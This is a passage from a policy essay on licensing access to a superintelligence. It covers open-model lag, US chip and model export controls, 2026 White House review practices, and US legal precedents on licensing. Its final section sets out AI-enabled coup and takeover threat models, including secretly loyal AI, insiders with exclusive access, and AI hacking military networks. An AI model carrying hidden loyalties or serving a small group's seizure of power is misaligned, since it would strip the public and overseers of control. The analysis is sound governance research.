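The methods differ too much to show a clear trend, and the general figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Companies also keep some of their best models private, so a developer's real lead starts before release.

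Six months is a reasonable guess for how long a restricted ability stays restricted today, and 18 months would be well beyond any of these estimates. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, so with a lag of six or seven months, an open model would have matched it in October or November. AISI cautioned in July that open models might not repeat that jump so quickly. But by late October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic allows only vetted organisations to do that kind of work.

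### Chip controls and Chinese laboratories

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so slowing them could extend the lead. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to prevent this.

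According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American buyers, because BIS fears chips will be diverted from there.

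The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is tiny by the standards of the leading companies, but it could be enough to train a strong model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the best open model of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s could do that in about seven months, with no capacity left for experiments.

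Early reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American companies have got better at preventing distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

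The release schedule alone makes a figure like that plausible. If a company publishes a model every six months and each is two months behind when it comes out, the company's best model is five months behind on average, because the gap grows until the next release. With a year between releases, the average rises to eight months.

But the United States also produces open models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, so if every Chinese model had vanished that day, the gap would have grown from 93 days to 177. Controls on China could therefore add at most about 84 days, unless the United States also restricted its own companies. It has been moving away from such restrictions. The November rule formally removed an unenforced export control on AI model weights from January 2025. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against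 it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly leave out open ones.

### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, much as they do nuclear material. Widely available AI systems with expert hacking or virology skills would let small groups mount attacks that once required a great power. States can deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, but a terrorist group has no AI project to lose, so governments have to deny it the capability.

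They propose three measures. Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights from theft. AI security means technical safeguards against misuse, which they compare to screening DNA orders. A user licence would fit best under AI security. They list checking customers' identities among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

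One strength of the proposal is that its measures support each other. A licence doesn't stop anyone from using stolen weights, but good information security makes theft less likely, and chip controls make stolen weights harder to run. The proposal also doesn't require rival states to trust each other much, because the United States and China would both suffer from a terrorist epidemic.

Its weak point is the comparison with uranium, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would attempt them. But she distinguishes a policy aimed at the frontier, meaning the best system at the time, from one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. Few can reach the frontier because doing so gets more expensive every year, whereas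 a fixed capability gets cheaper. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Six and a half months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index after training with about one eighty-sixth as many operations. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Grok's training may have been unusually inefficient, but even a tenfold fall in the operations needed would soon make a chip threshold obsolete.

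Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, a society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer but objects to treating them as a permanent solution.

### Whether licensing is feasible at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. They wrote that malicious developers would ignore the licence, and that monitoring the world's data centres for unlicensed training would take unprecedented international cooperation. Falling costs would put powerful models within reach of more people. Licensing would also concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that everyone depended on the same few models and was exposed to the same flaws.

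They were criticising licences for developers, and some of the conditions they assumed have since changed. Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict what particular customers can do with their models, without needing anyone else's cooperation. Monitoring of data centres has also begun without a worldwide agreement, because the United States can attach conditions to chips that everyone wants. In 2023 no public model had abilities that obviously called for restriction, but in April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen.

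However, the premise about costs has held up well, and so has the one about developers who don't ask for permission, since a provider can license only its own system. In a newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They still think it gains a few months at most, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. So the disagreement with Toner, and even with many supporters of licensing, is now largely about how useful those few months would be.

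### What a delay is worth

The earlier risk formula gives a rough answer. With ten million users of an unrestricted system, the expected number of successful mass attacks was 0.1 a year. Suppose that a licence for dangerous tasks limits them to 300,000 people, which lowers the figure to 0.003, and that an unlicensed equal later brings it back to 0.1. Suppose also that defences take 18 months to build, starting on the day the system arrives, and then stop nine in ten attacks. The results over ten years are as follows:

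| Lead | Attacks avoided during the lead | Attacks afterwards, no new defences | Attacks afterwards, with defences | Ten-year risk, no new defences | Ten-year risk, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 0.235 | 63% | 21% |
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.185 | 61% | 17% |
| 18 months | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 57% | 9% |

Without new defences, a six-month lead barely changes the ten-year risk, and an 18-month lead still leaves it above 50%. With defences, the 18-month lead cuts the risk by more than half, because attackers get the system only when the defences are ready. After a six-month lead, attackers have a year to use the system against a poorly defended society.

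A short delay has value even without defences, because the lead avoids the same number of attacks either way. If each attack killed 10 million people, reducing the expected number of attacks by 0.05 would prevent about 500,000 expected deaths. The break-even rule for excluding a user works month by month, since the benefits and drawbacks of exclusion both stop when the lead ends. An exclusion that is justified for ten years is therefore also justified for six months.

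A short lead makes it harder to justify the work of setting up a licensing system. If a government needed two years to pass a law, appoint a licensor and write the tests, a six-month lead would end long before anyone got a licence, so the licensing institution would have to exist before the superintelligence did.

The licence must also not slow the defences. Suppose it kept the system from so many hospitals and software maintainers that the defences took 24 months instead of 18. With a six-month lead, the expected number of attacks over ten years would then be about 0.23, almost the same as with no licence. This is a serious worry because much of the repair work for Glasswing's findings fell to people outside the programme.

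New versions of the system would bring new dangerous abilities while older abilities spread, so a licensor would always have something to restrict but could not restrict any one ability for long. It would make sense for the licence requirement to expire separately for each task. When an independent tester such as AISI found that a freely available system could do a licensed task equally well, the requirement for that task would lapse unless the licensor could show that it still prevented harm, for instance because the free system needed hardware that few attackers could afford.

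Toner is pessimistic about the case closest to the one-day system, in which AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She thinks adaptation might fail too. A longer lead would be more valuable in that case, but probably also harder to get.

### Using the system to keep the lead

All the gaps were measured in a world where nobody has a superintelligence. A defender of licensing can reply that the one-day system would help its holders stay ahead by protecting its own weights, detecting distillation and doing research faster than any rival.

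We can't tell from current trends how faster research would change the lead. According to The Decoder, one study found that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by the same 5.7 months, so they can complete tasks about half as long. If the one-day system made ability double every month and followers stayed 5.7 months behind, they would be about 50 times less capable than the leader. If they instead stayed half as capable, because they could copy each advance about as easily as they do now, they would be only one month behind, and the time to prepare would shrink from nearly six months to one.

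Even a growing lead does not keep a fixed capability restricted. If the danger is a system that can design an epidemic, the leader's move to a better system protects the public mainly to the extent that the better system can defend against the older one. Toner thinks such a defence would work to some extent in some cases. To make the restriction permanent, the holders would have to stop everyone else from ever reaching the dangerous level.

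Keeping the capability restricted would take far more than a licensing office. Governments would have to track chips in every country and keep lowering the threshold as training came to need less computing power. If the computing power needed for the one-day system halved every year, a rule that first covered clusters of 100,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about 100 within ten years. Every country with a capable laboratory would have to forbid publishing model weights. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters would also restrict researchers' publications and moves abroad. They point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is much harder to get than the knowledge of how to train a model.

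Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage a rival's project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres, if the rival seems close to a "strategic monopoly" that would leave everyone else at its mercy. A country that used a superintelligence to stop all others from building one would look like such a rival, even if it said its aim was to stop terrorists. Its attempt to extend its lead could then start the conflict that the licence was supposed to help prevent.

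A more realistic arrangement would let each leading state have its own system and license its own users, while all of them agreed to keep such systems from everyone else. Members of a US–Chinese dialogue convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have discussed whether the two countries could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state groups. Under this arrangement, no country would have to stay ahead, but the restriction would last only as long as the least careful participant kept its weights secure. The United States would also have to stop its companies from publishing models above an agreed level, which it has so far declined to do.

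## Who grants the licences, and what binds them

Whoever decides who may use a superintelligence has power over everyone who wants to use it, even if the restriction lasts only six months. The United States experienced this on a smaller scale in 2026, when its government began deciding when certain AI models could go on sale and to which customers. It had no licensing law, and the president had just signed an order disclaiming any licence requirement.

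### The US government's decisions in 2026

Since 2024 a civilian office in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the office reported completing more than 40 assessments (Tillipman, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, 2026). By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and the White House was planning a stronger arrangement.

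President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. It asked for a month's early access to new models, down from 90 days in a previous draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

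The result was Executive Order 14409, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. Participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, and under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

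Choosing trusted partners is the part closest to a user licence, and also the vaguest. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have a model before everyone else. The order's 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, although many press reports described it as a review before public release. The public might wait indefinitely.

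On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled only days earlier, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. This is a practical reason to set up a way of checking users before a restriction requires it.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the administration had approved. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), the company did this at the government's request but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for just over 100 cyber defence organisations and infrastructure providers. On 8 July the administration approved a broad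 launch of GPT-5.6, and Fable 5 returned to general use over the summer.

The order's deadline for a voluntary framework was 1 August. On 3 August, officials announced that they had finished it, but they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). More than ten companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. Writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators had written before the meeting to ask what standards the government was using and why it had restricted Anthropic's models. No single official was in charge of the work, which the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading jointly.

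By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for the rules to be published. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies had read them, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Firms that wanted to become trusted partners did not know the criteria, and no application form had been published. In June, the law firm A&O Shearman had advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection.

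On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in American official documents the term now covers ordinary chatbots. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies promised: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories accepted that some of it might later become law. The promises restrain the companies but not the officials who approve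 customers.

The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October and, as far as is publicly known, remained so in early December.

### Whether this was licensing

Critics with very different politics thought so. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government was setting the standards, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could have a model, all without authority from Congress. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. Saif Khan, who advised President Biden on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

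Others defended early government testing, or at least the order's restraint. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supported a government benchmark for measuring when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, as a sturdier basis for review than Biden's 2023 order. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred CAISI's voluntary tests to compulsory approval because it feared that officials would hold models "hostage for political concessions". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the June order "gets the balance right". In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also concluded that the order stopped short of formal licensing, but raised the concern that a voluntary review would miss developers who declined to take part.

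Both groups can be right, because most of the defenders were judging the order and most of the critics were judging what officials did afterwards. The order gave no agency the power to refuse a new model. But the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving its customers and then approved some of those customers, which was in effect discretionary licensing. OpenAI's case is less clear, since the company agreed to a request. But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, so refusing would have been risky.

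The government also didn't need export controls to put pressure on companies. Tillipman explains how it could use its own purchases to make a voluntary review compulsory without calling it a licence. An agency might first give bidders a better score if their models had gone through the review, and later refuse to consider any others. Contractors would pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so a developer that had never signed a federal contract could still have to comply. Similarly, security guidance for cloud computing became a practical condition of selling to the government and eventually a statute.

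Even some critics accept that the government may sometimes have to act quickly. The Center for American Progress allows that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. The delays were also short, at about two weeks for the first Mythos users and 12 days for GPT-5.6. It is much harder to defend the lack of any standard from which a company could learn why it had to wait or what would end the wait. Without one, the Center for American Progress notes, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect under a secret framework.

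### How American courts restrain permits for speech

American judges have long dealt with officials who decide in advance who may speak. In April 1963 Fred Shuttlesworth, a Black minister, helped lead 52 people on a civil rights march through Birmingham, Alabama, without a parade permit. The city commission could refuse a permit whenever it thought the public's welfare, morals or convenience required it. One commissioner had already made clear that the marchers would never get one.

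In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction for marching without a permit. It held that a law requiring permission to speak must contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide the licensor, and that people may ignore a law that doesn't. Allowing people to ignore a faulty law works much better for marches than for designing viruses, so a licensing system for dangerous tasks would need a quick way for people to challenge bad rules before they had a reason to break them.

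*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) limited how long censors could delay a film. Ronald Freedman had shown a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must then prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the judge must rule promptly. The justices reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor is less responsive to free expression than a court.

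An official who licensed access to a superintelligence would have a similar bias. Everyone would know who had approved a user who carried out an attack, but if a refused researcher would have found a treatment, probably nobody would find out. Officials who want to keep their jobs would therefore have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants. A deadline and an outside judge would partly correct for this bias.

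The Supreme Court has since relaxed these rules for permits that do not depend on what people say. In 2002 it decided that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*'s full procedure, although the city still needed adequate standards and court review.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court also treated a nominally voluntary arrangement as censorship, even though the Rhode Island commission behind it had no power to ban anything. The commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Distributors stopped selling the books. A company in OpenAI's position could make a similar argument, if access to a model counts as speech at all.

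### Whether those rules reach access to a model

It is unsettled whether the US Constitution protects a user's access to a superintelligence. The most helpful precedent for users is probably *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it kept people away from places where they read the news, look for work and argue about politics, when a narrower law could have targeted contact with children. Requiring a licence for all uses of a superintelligence would have much the same fault, since people would also use it to write, study and campaign.

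A developer might argue that publishing software is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program's source code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it restrained speech without proper standards, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. A different appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a model's weights, because nobody can read them.

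Courts may also doubt that a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

So the narrower the licence, the less these rules are likely to constrain it. A licence that covers only making a pathogen regulates conduct, as the select agent rules do. A licence to ask for a pathogen's design falls between conduct and speech, because the design is information but also most of the work of making the pathogen. A prudent legislature would follow the speech cases there even if no court required it to, because people who need a licence for their work benefit from definite standards and prompt decisions.

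The export controls of June had unusually weak safeguards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the statute that courts normally use to review federal agencies. A company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, but it can't bring the ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. This makes export controls convenient in an emergency but a poor basis for a permanent licence.

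### What a refused applicant should be able to do

The US constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out how courts should decide how much process is due. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost.

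Under the one-day system, everything on this list would be large. In the earlier example of ten million applicants, a very good check wrongly refuses about 100,000 harmless people and stops 0.9 attackers on average. If half of those harmless people appealed and each appeal took four hours, the appeals would occupy about 100 full-time staff for a year, which is a small expense. If nine in ten appeals succeeded, 45,000 people would get their access back.

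The larger drawback is that attackers can appeal too. If every refused attacker appealed and one in ten won, the average number of attackers with access would rise from 0.1 to 0.19, and the yearly risk of mass harm from about 1 percent to 1.9 percent. If, as before, an attack would kill 10 million people and other measures stop all but one in 200 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the extra risk costs about $100,000 a year for each harmless person readmitted. Appeals are then worthwhile only if access is worth more than that. If access is worth $20,000 a year, the appeal body must readmit no more than about one refused attacker in 50 for appeals to be worthwhile.

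Appeals can therefore safely correct provable mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name, but they shouldn't just be a second guess about each person's character. Requiring a licence only for dangerous tasks also makes the wait for an appeal less harmful, because people can still use the system for everything else.

Some refusals would rest on secret intelligence. The closest precedent may be the American no-fly list, which also restricts people because of what officials think they might do. For years the government would not confirm whether someone was on it. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated due process, since people had no real chance to answer the case against them. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, where it could, giving them an unclassified summary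 of the reasons. An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019. A summary can contain too little detail for an applicant to answer, so a licensor could also let a security-cleared lawyer see the full file and argue for the applicant, as Britain does in some immigration cases.

### Rule-bound and discretionary licences

American courts generally give due process protection to an expected benefit only if the law entitles the person to it. Someone who meets the published conditions for a licence has such a claim, but someone who depends on an official's discretion usually doesn't. A person who already holds a licence is in a stronger position, and the Supreme Court held in 1971 that a state can't suspend a driver's licence without a proper hearing.

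Gun law has moved in the same direction. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Court struck down New York's rule that applicants for a licence to carry a handgun had to show a special need. In a footnote, the Court left room for licences granted under fixed rules, borrowing the phrase about definite standards from *Shuttlesworth*. It added that long waits or very high fees could still make such a scheme unlawful.

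An attacker can prepare to meet published conditions, and officials might have good reason to suspect an applicant who meets them all. If discretion to refuse such applicants let the licensor stop 95 percent of attackers instead of 90, it would halve the risk from those who get through, which is a real benefit if the worst outcome is an epidemic. But nobody could check whether discretion had achieved this, and officials would have the chance every day to refuse a rival or a critic.

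A reasonable compromise is a licence governed by rules, with an exception for emergencies. The licensor could suspend anyone at once on specific evidence that they were planning harm, but would have to show the evidence to a judge within a few days or restore access. Suspension has to be immediate because the one-day system could do the harm before a hearing could be arranged.

The law also has to settle what happens if the licensor misses a deadline. In speech cases, the rule favours the speaker. For dangerous tasks, granting the licence automatically would be reckless, because an attacker could flood the office with applications and wait. It would be safer to let the applicant treat silence as a refusal and go straight to court, where the licensor would have to justify the delay.

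### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states are trying to restrict licensors of this kind in advance. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, the first such law, lets the state's public bodies restrict lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and closely tailored to a compelling public interest. Reason (2026) reports that a New Hampshire bill has a similar aim, and that the White House's legislative proposals of March 2026 would stop states from regulating the use of AI for otherwise lawful purposes.

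Montana could probably justify requiring a licence to design pathogens, because preventing mass murder is surely a compelling interest. It probably could not justify requiring one for every use of a superintelligence, because it would have to explain why a person writing a novel needed a licence. This standard is close to the proportionality test. But a state law can't override a federal licence, and Montana's law doesn't require a company to accept any particular customer. It also protects only "lawful" use, and a later legislature could make unlicensed use unlawful.

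### Companies, governments and independent bodies

Who grants the licences matters partly because these constitutional rules restrain governments, not companies. If Anthropic refuses an applicant under its own access programme, the applicant has whatever rights the contract gives, which may be none.

| Licensor | What it knows | Main conflict of interest | What holds it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
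| AI company | The model's abilities and each user's requests | It profits from customers and competes with some of them | Contracts, competition law and reputation |
| Government agency | Criminal records and secret intelligence, but often little about the model | It can favour allies, and it uses AI itself | Courts, legislators and voters, if they can see its decisions |
| Independent public body | Whatever the law lets it demand from both | It may depend on the industry for staff and advice | Its statute, auditors and an appeal tribunal |
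| International agency | What member states and companies disclose | Its members are rivals | Its governing board, often weakly |

The company that runs the system is in the best position to check users, because it sees every request. But it would be deciding who gets a tool that its competitors need, and it might be more lenient with the customers who pay it the most. One OpenAI executive told Politico that no single laboratory should make such decisions unilaterally, according to Just Security.

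Yicai's report describes how the companies disagree about who should set the rules. OpenAI wants one national standard in place of separate state laws. Anthropic supports compulsory tests, independent evaluation and giving the government power to block dangerous models. Google prefers an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and warn that these would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. Each position more or less suits the company's business. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason not to let any of them write the rules alone.

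A government can search police records and act on intelligence that no company should have, and only a government can make unlicensed use a crime. But its agencies have their own interests. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it might value a model's hacking ability for reasons it would never publish. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract when it restricted the company's models. It had declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products, and a judge had temporarily blocked both measures, as Tillipman recounts. The June restrictions may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but without a published standard the government had no good way to prove it.

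Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes. One would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

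Under the other repair, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, would consult the government's cybersecurity agencies and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This seems the more important change for a user licence. An applicant can prove that it runs a power station or maintains widely used software, so nobody has to guess at its intentions, and a judge can check whether the licensor treated two power stations alike. Criteria like these would still leave out individual researchers with good projects, so the licensor would need a separate route for them.

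The proposed assessors would not be fully independent of the Defense Department, which would appoint them, sponsors several of them, and includes the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake, but they might hesitate to accuse their main customer of bad faith. Under Tillipman's proposal, the roles would be more separate. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside assessors would run the tests, and the NSA would contribute classified details about threats without controlling the decision. The test questions would stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press similarly suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review.

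The same division would work for licensing users. A legislature would decide which tasks need a licence, and a standards body would write the conditions. Providers would check applicants and keep records. Police and intelligence agencies could object to an applicant, but a separate tribunal would rule on the objection. A minister who wanted to shut out an opponent would then need help from several people with different employers. The licensor would also have to publish how many people it refused, why, and how often the tribunal overruled it.

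None of this works if one person can dismiss everyone involved. Independent agencies in the United States have usually relied on fixed terms to keep presidents from firing their leaders at will, but Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have weakened that protection. Licence holders could also capture an independent body, as dentists did with North Carolina's dental board, and the risk is greater if few other people understand the technology. Appointing members from outside the industry would help, as would barring members from working for a licence holder soon after they leave.

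An international agency would be harder for any one government or company to control, but it would be a poor judge of individual applicants. It would have no police records, and its members would disagree about whether a dissident was a danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for OpenAI's 2023 proposal, inspects states and leaves them to license their own reactor operators. Its powers also depend heavily on cooperation, and North Korea was able to expel its inspectors in 2002. A similar agency for AI could audit each country's licensor, check for unlicensed copies of the system, and hear complaints that a country was refusing foreigners without cause. Countries without their own superintelligence would probably care most about the complaints process.

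## The power of licensed users over everyone else

A licensor that followed every rule could still create a class of very powerful licence holders. If it licensed only careful companies and honest public bodies, those licence holders could use a superintelligence while their competitors, critics and opponents could not. The power this gave them would depend on what the licence covered.

### What a licence adds to its holder's power

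A licence for every use of the one-day system would give its holder an enormous economic advantage. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that a business would outcompete all others if it alone had superintelligence.

The lead might also keep growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if growth speeds up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose a follower's output after t years is 1/(10 − t), and a leader six months further along produces 1/(9.5 − t). The leader produces 5 percent more than the follower at the start, twice as much after nine years, and seven times as much five months later. No economy could follow that curve to its end, where output becomes infinite, but the leader would only need to follow it long enough to buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations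 before others saw their value.

Licensed users would also have an advantage in persuasion. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warns that whoever controls a model that people use for all their reading and writing can shape what they believe. The provider would hold most of that power, but a licensed political party would have a smaller version of it, since it could write a different argument for every voter overnight while its rivals used weaker tools.

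Surveillance used to need a large staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and any of them might have revealed its secrets. The one-day system could read a whole country's messages without such a staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it could put real pressure on the government.

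Force depends more on equipment such as drones, which a licence doesn't provide. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack can let the attacker take control of the victim's weapons as well as disable them.

If a licence were needed only for virology and hacking, and everyone could use the system for ordinary work, licence holders would have little extra advantage in business or campaigning. But they would still have the abilities closest to force and spying. For example, a security firm licensed to use the system to break into its clients' networks could also use it to break into a newspaper's.

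### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people take over a country, even an established democracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and enough refusals will defeat the attempt.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs, so their refusal would matter much less.
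3. The AI could end up serving only a few people. Leaders could order systems that obey them alone, someone could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.
4. Exclusive access could arise quickly. Once AI does most AI research, one project might pull far ahead, and its leaders might keep the best systems to themselves.
5. The group could use these systems to plan, to break into military networks, to design weapons, or to hide loyalties in the software an army buys.
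6. It would not have to defeat the whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when other units stayed out.

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 supports the first step. Hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. OpenAI cites David Hume's observation that rulers have only popular opinion to support them, and suggests that this may stop being true once machines can supply both the state's force and its revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a government must avoid angering its own soldiers and police, who could overthrow it or stand by while others did. Automated forces would weaken that restraint too.

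The fourth step matters most for licensing. Access would not be exclusive if thousands of rival organisations held licences, but a licence for customers does not restrict the developer's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next system before anyone outside does, and gradually start using it for their own ends. A licensing law that left out internal use would not check the people with the most access. Licensing could also give these insiders a respectable reason to keep others out, since they could truthfully say that the system was dangerous.

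Some steps in this argument are less secure than the first. Replacing an army would take a great many machines and the factories to build them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that AI systems can contribute to a coup, but that coordination among them is not enough to carry one out. It also draws on research suggesting that military units decide whether to obey partly by looking at who seems to be in control. Plotters could perhaps use AI to fake signs of control. They would also have to trust that a system capable of taking over a country would then hand it to them. The argument therefore shows that such a takeover is possible, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely it is.

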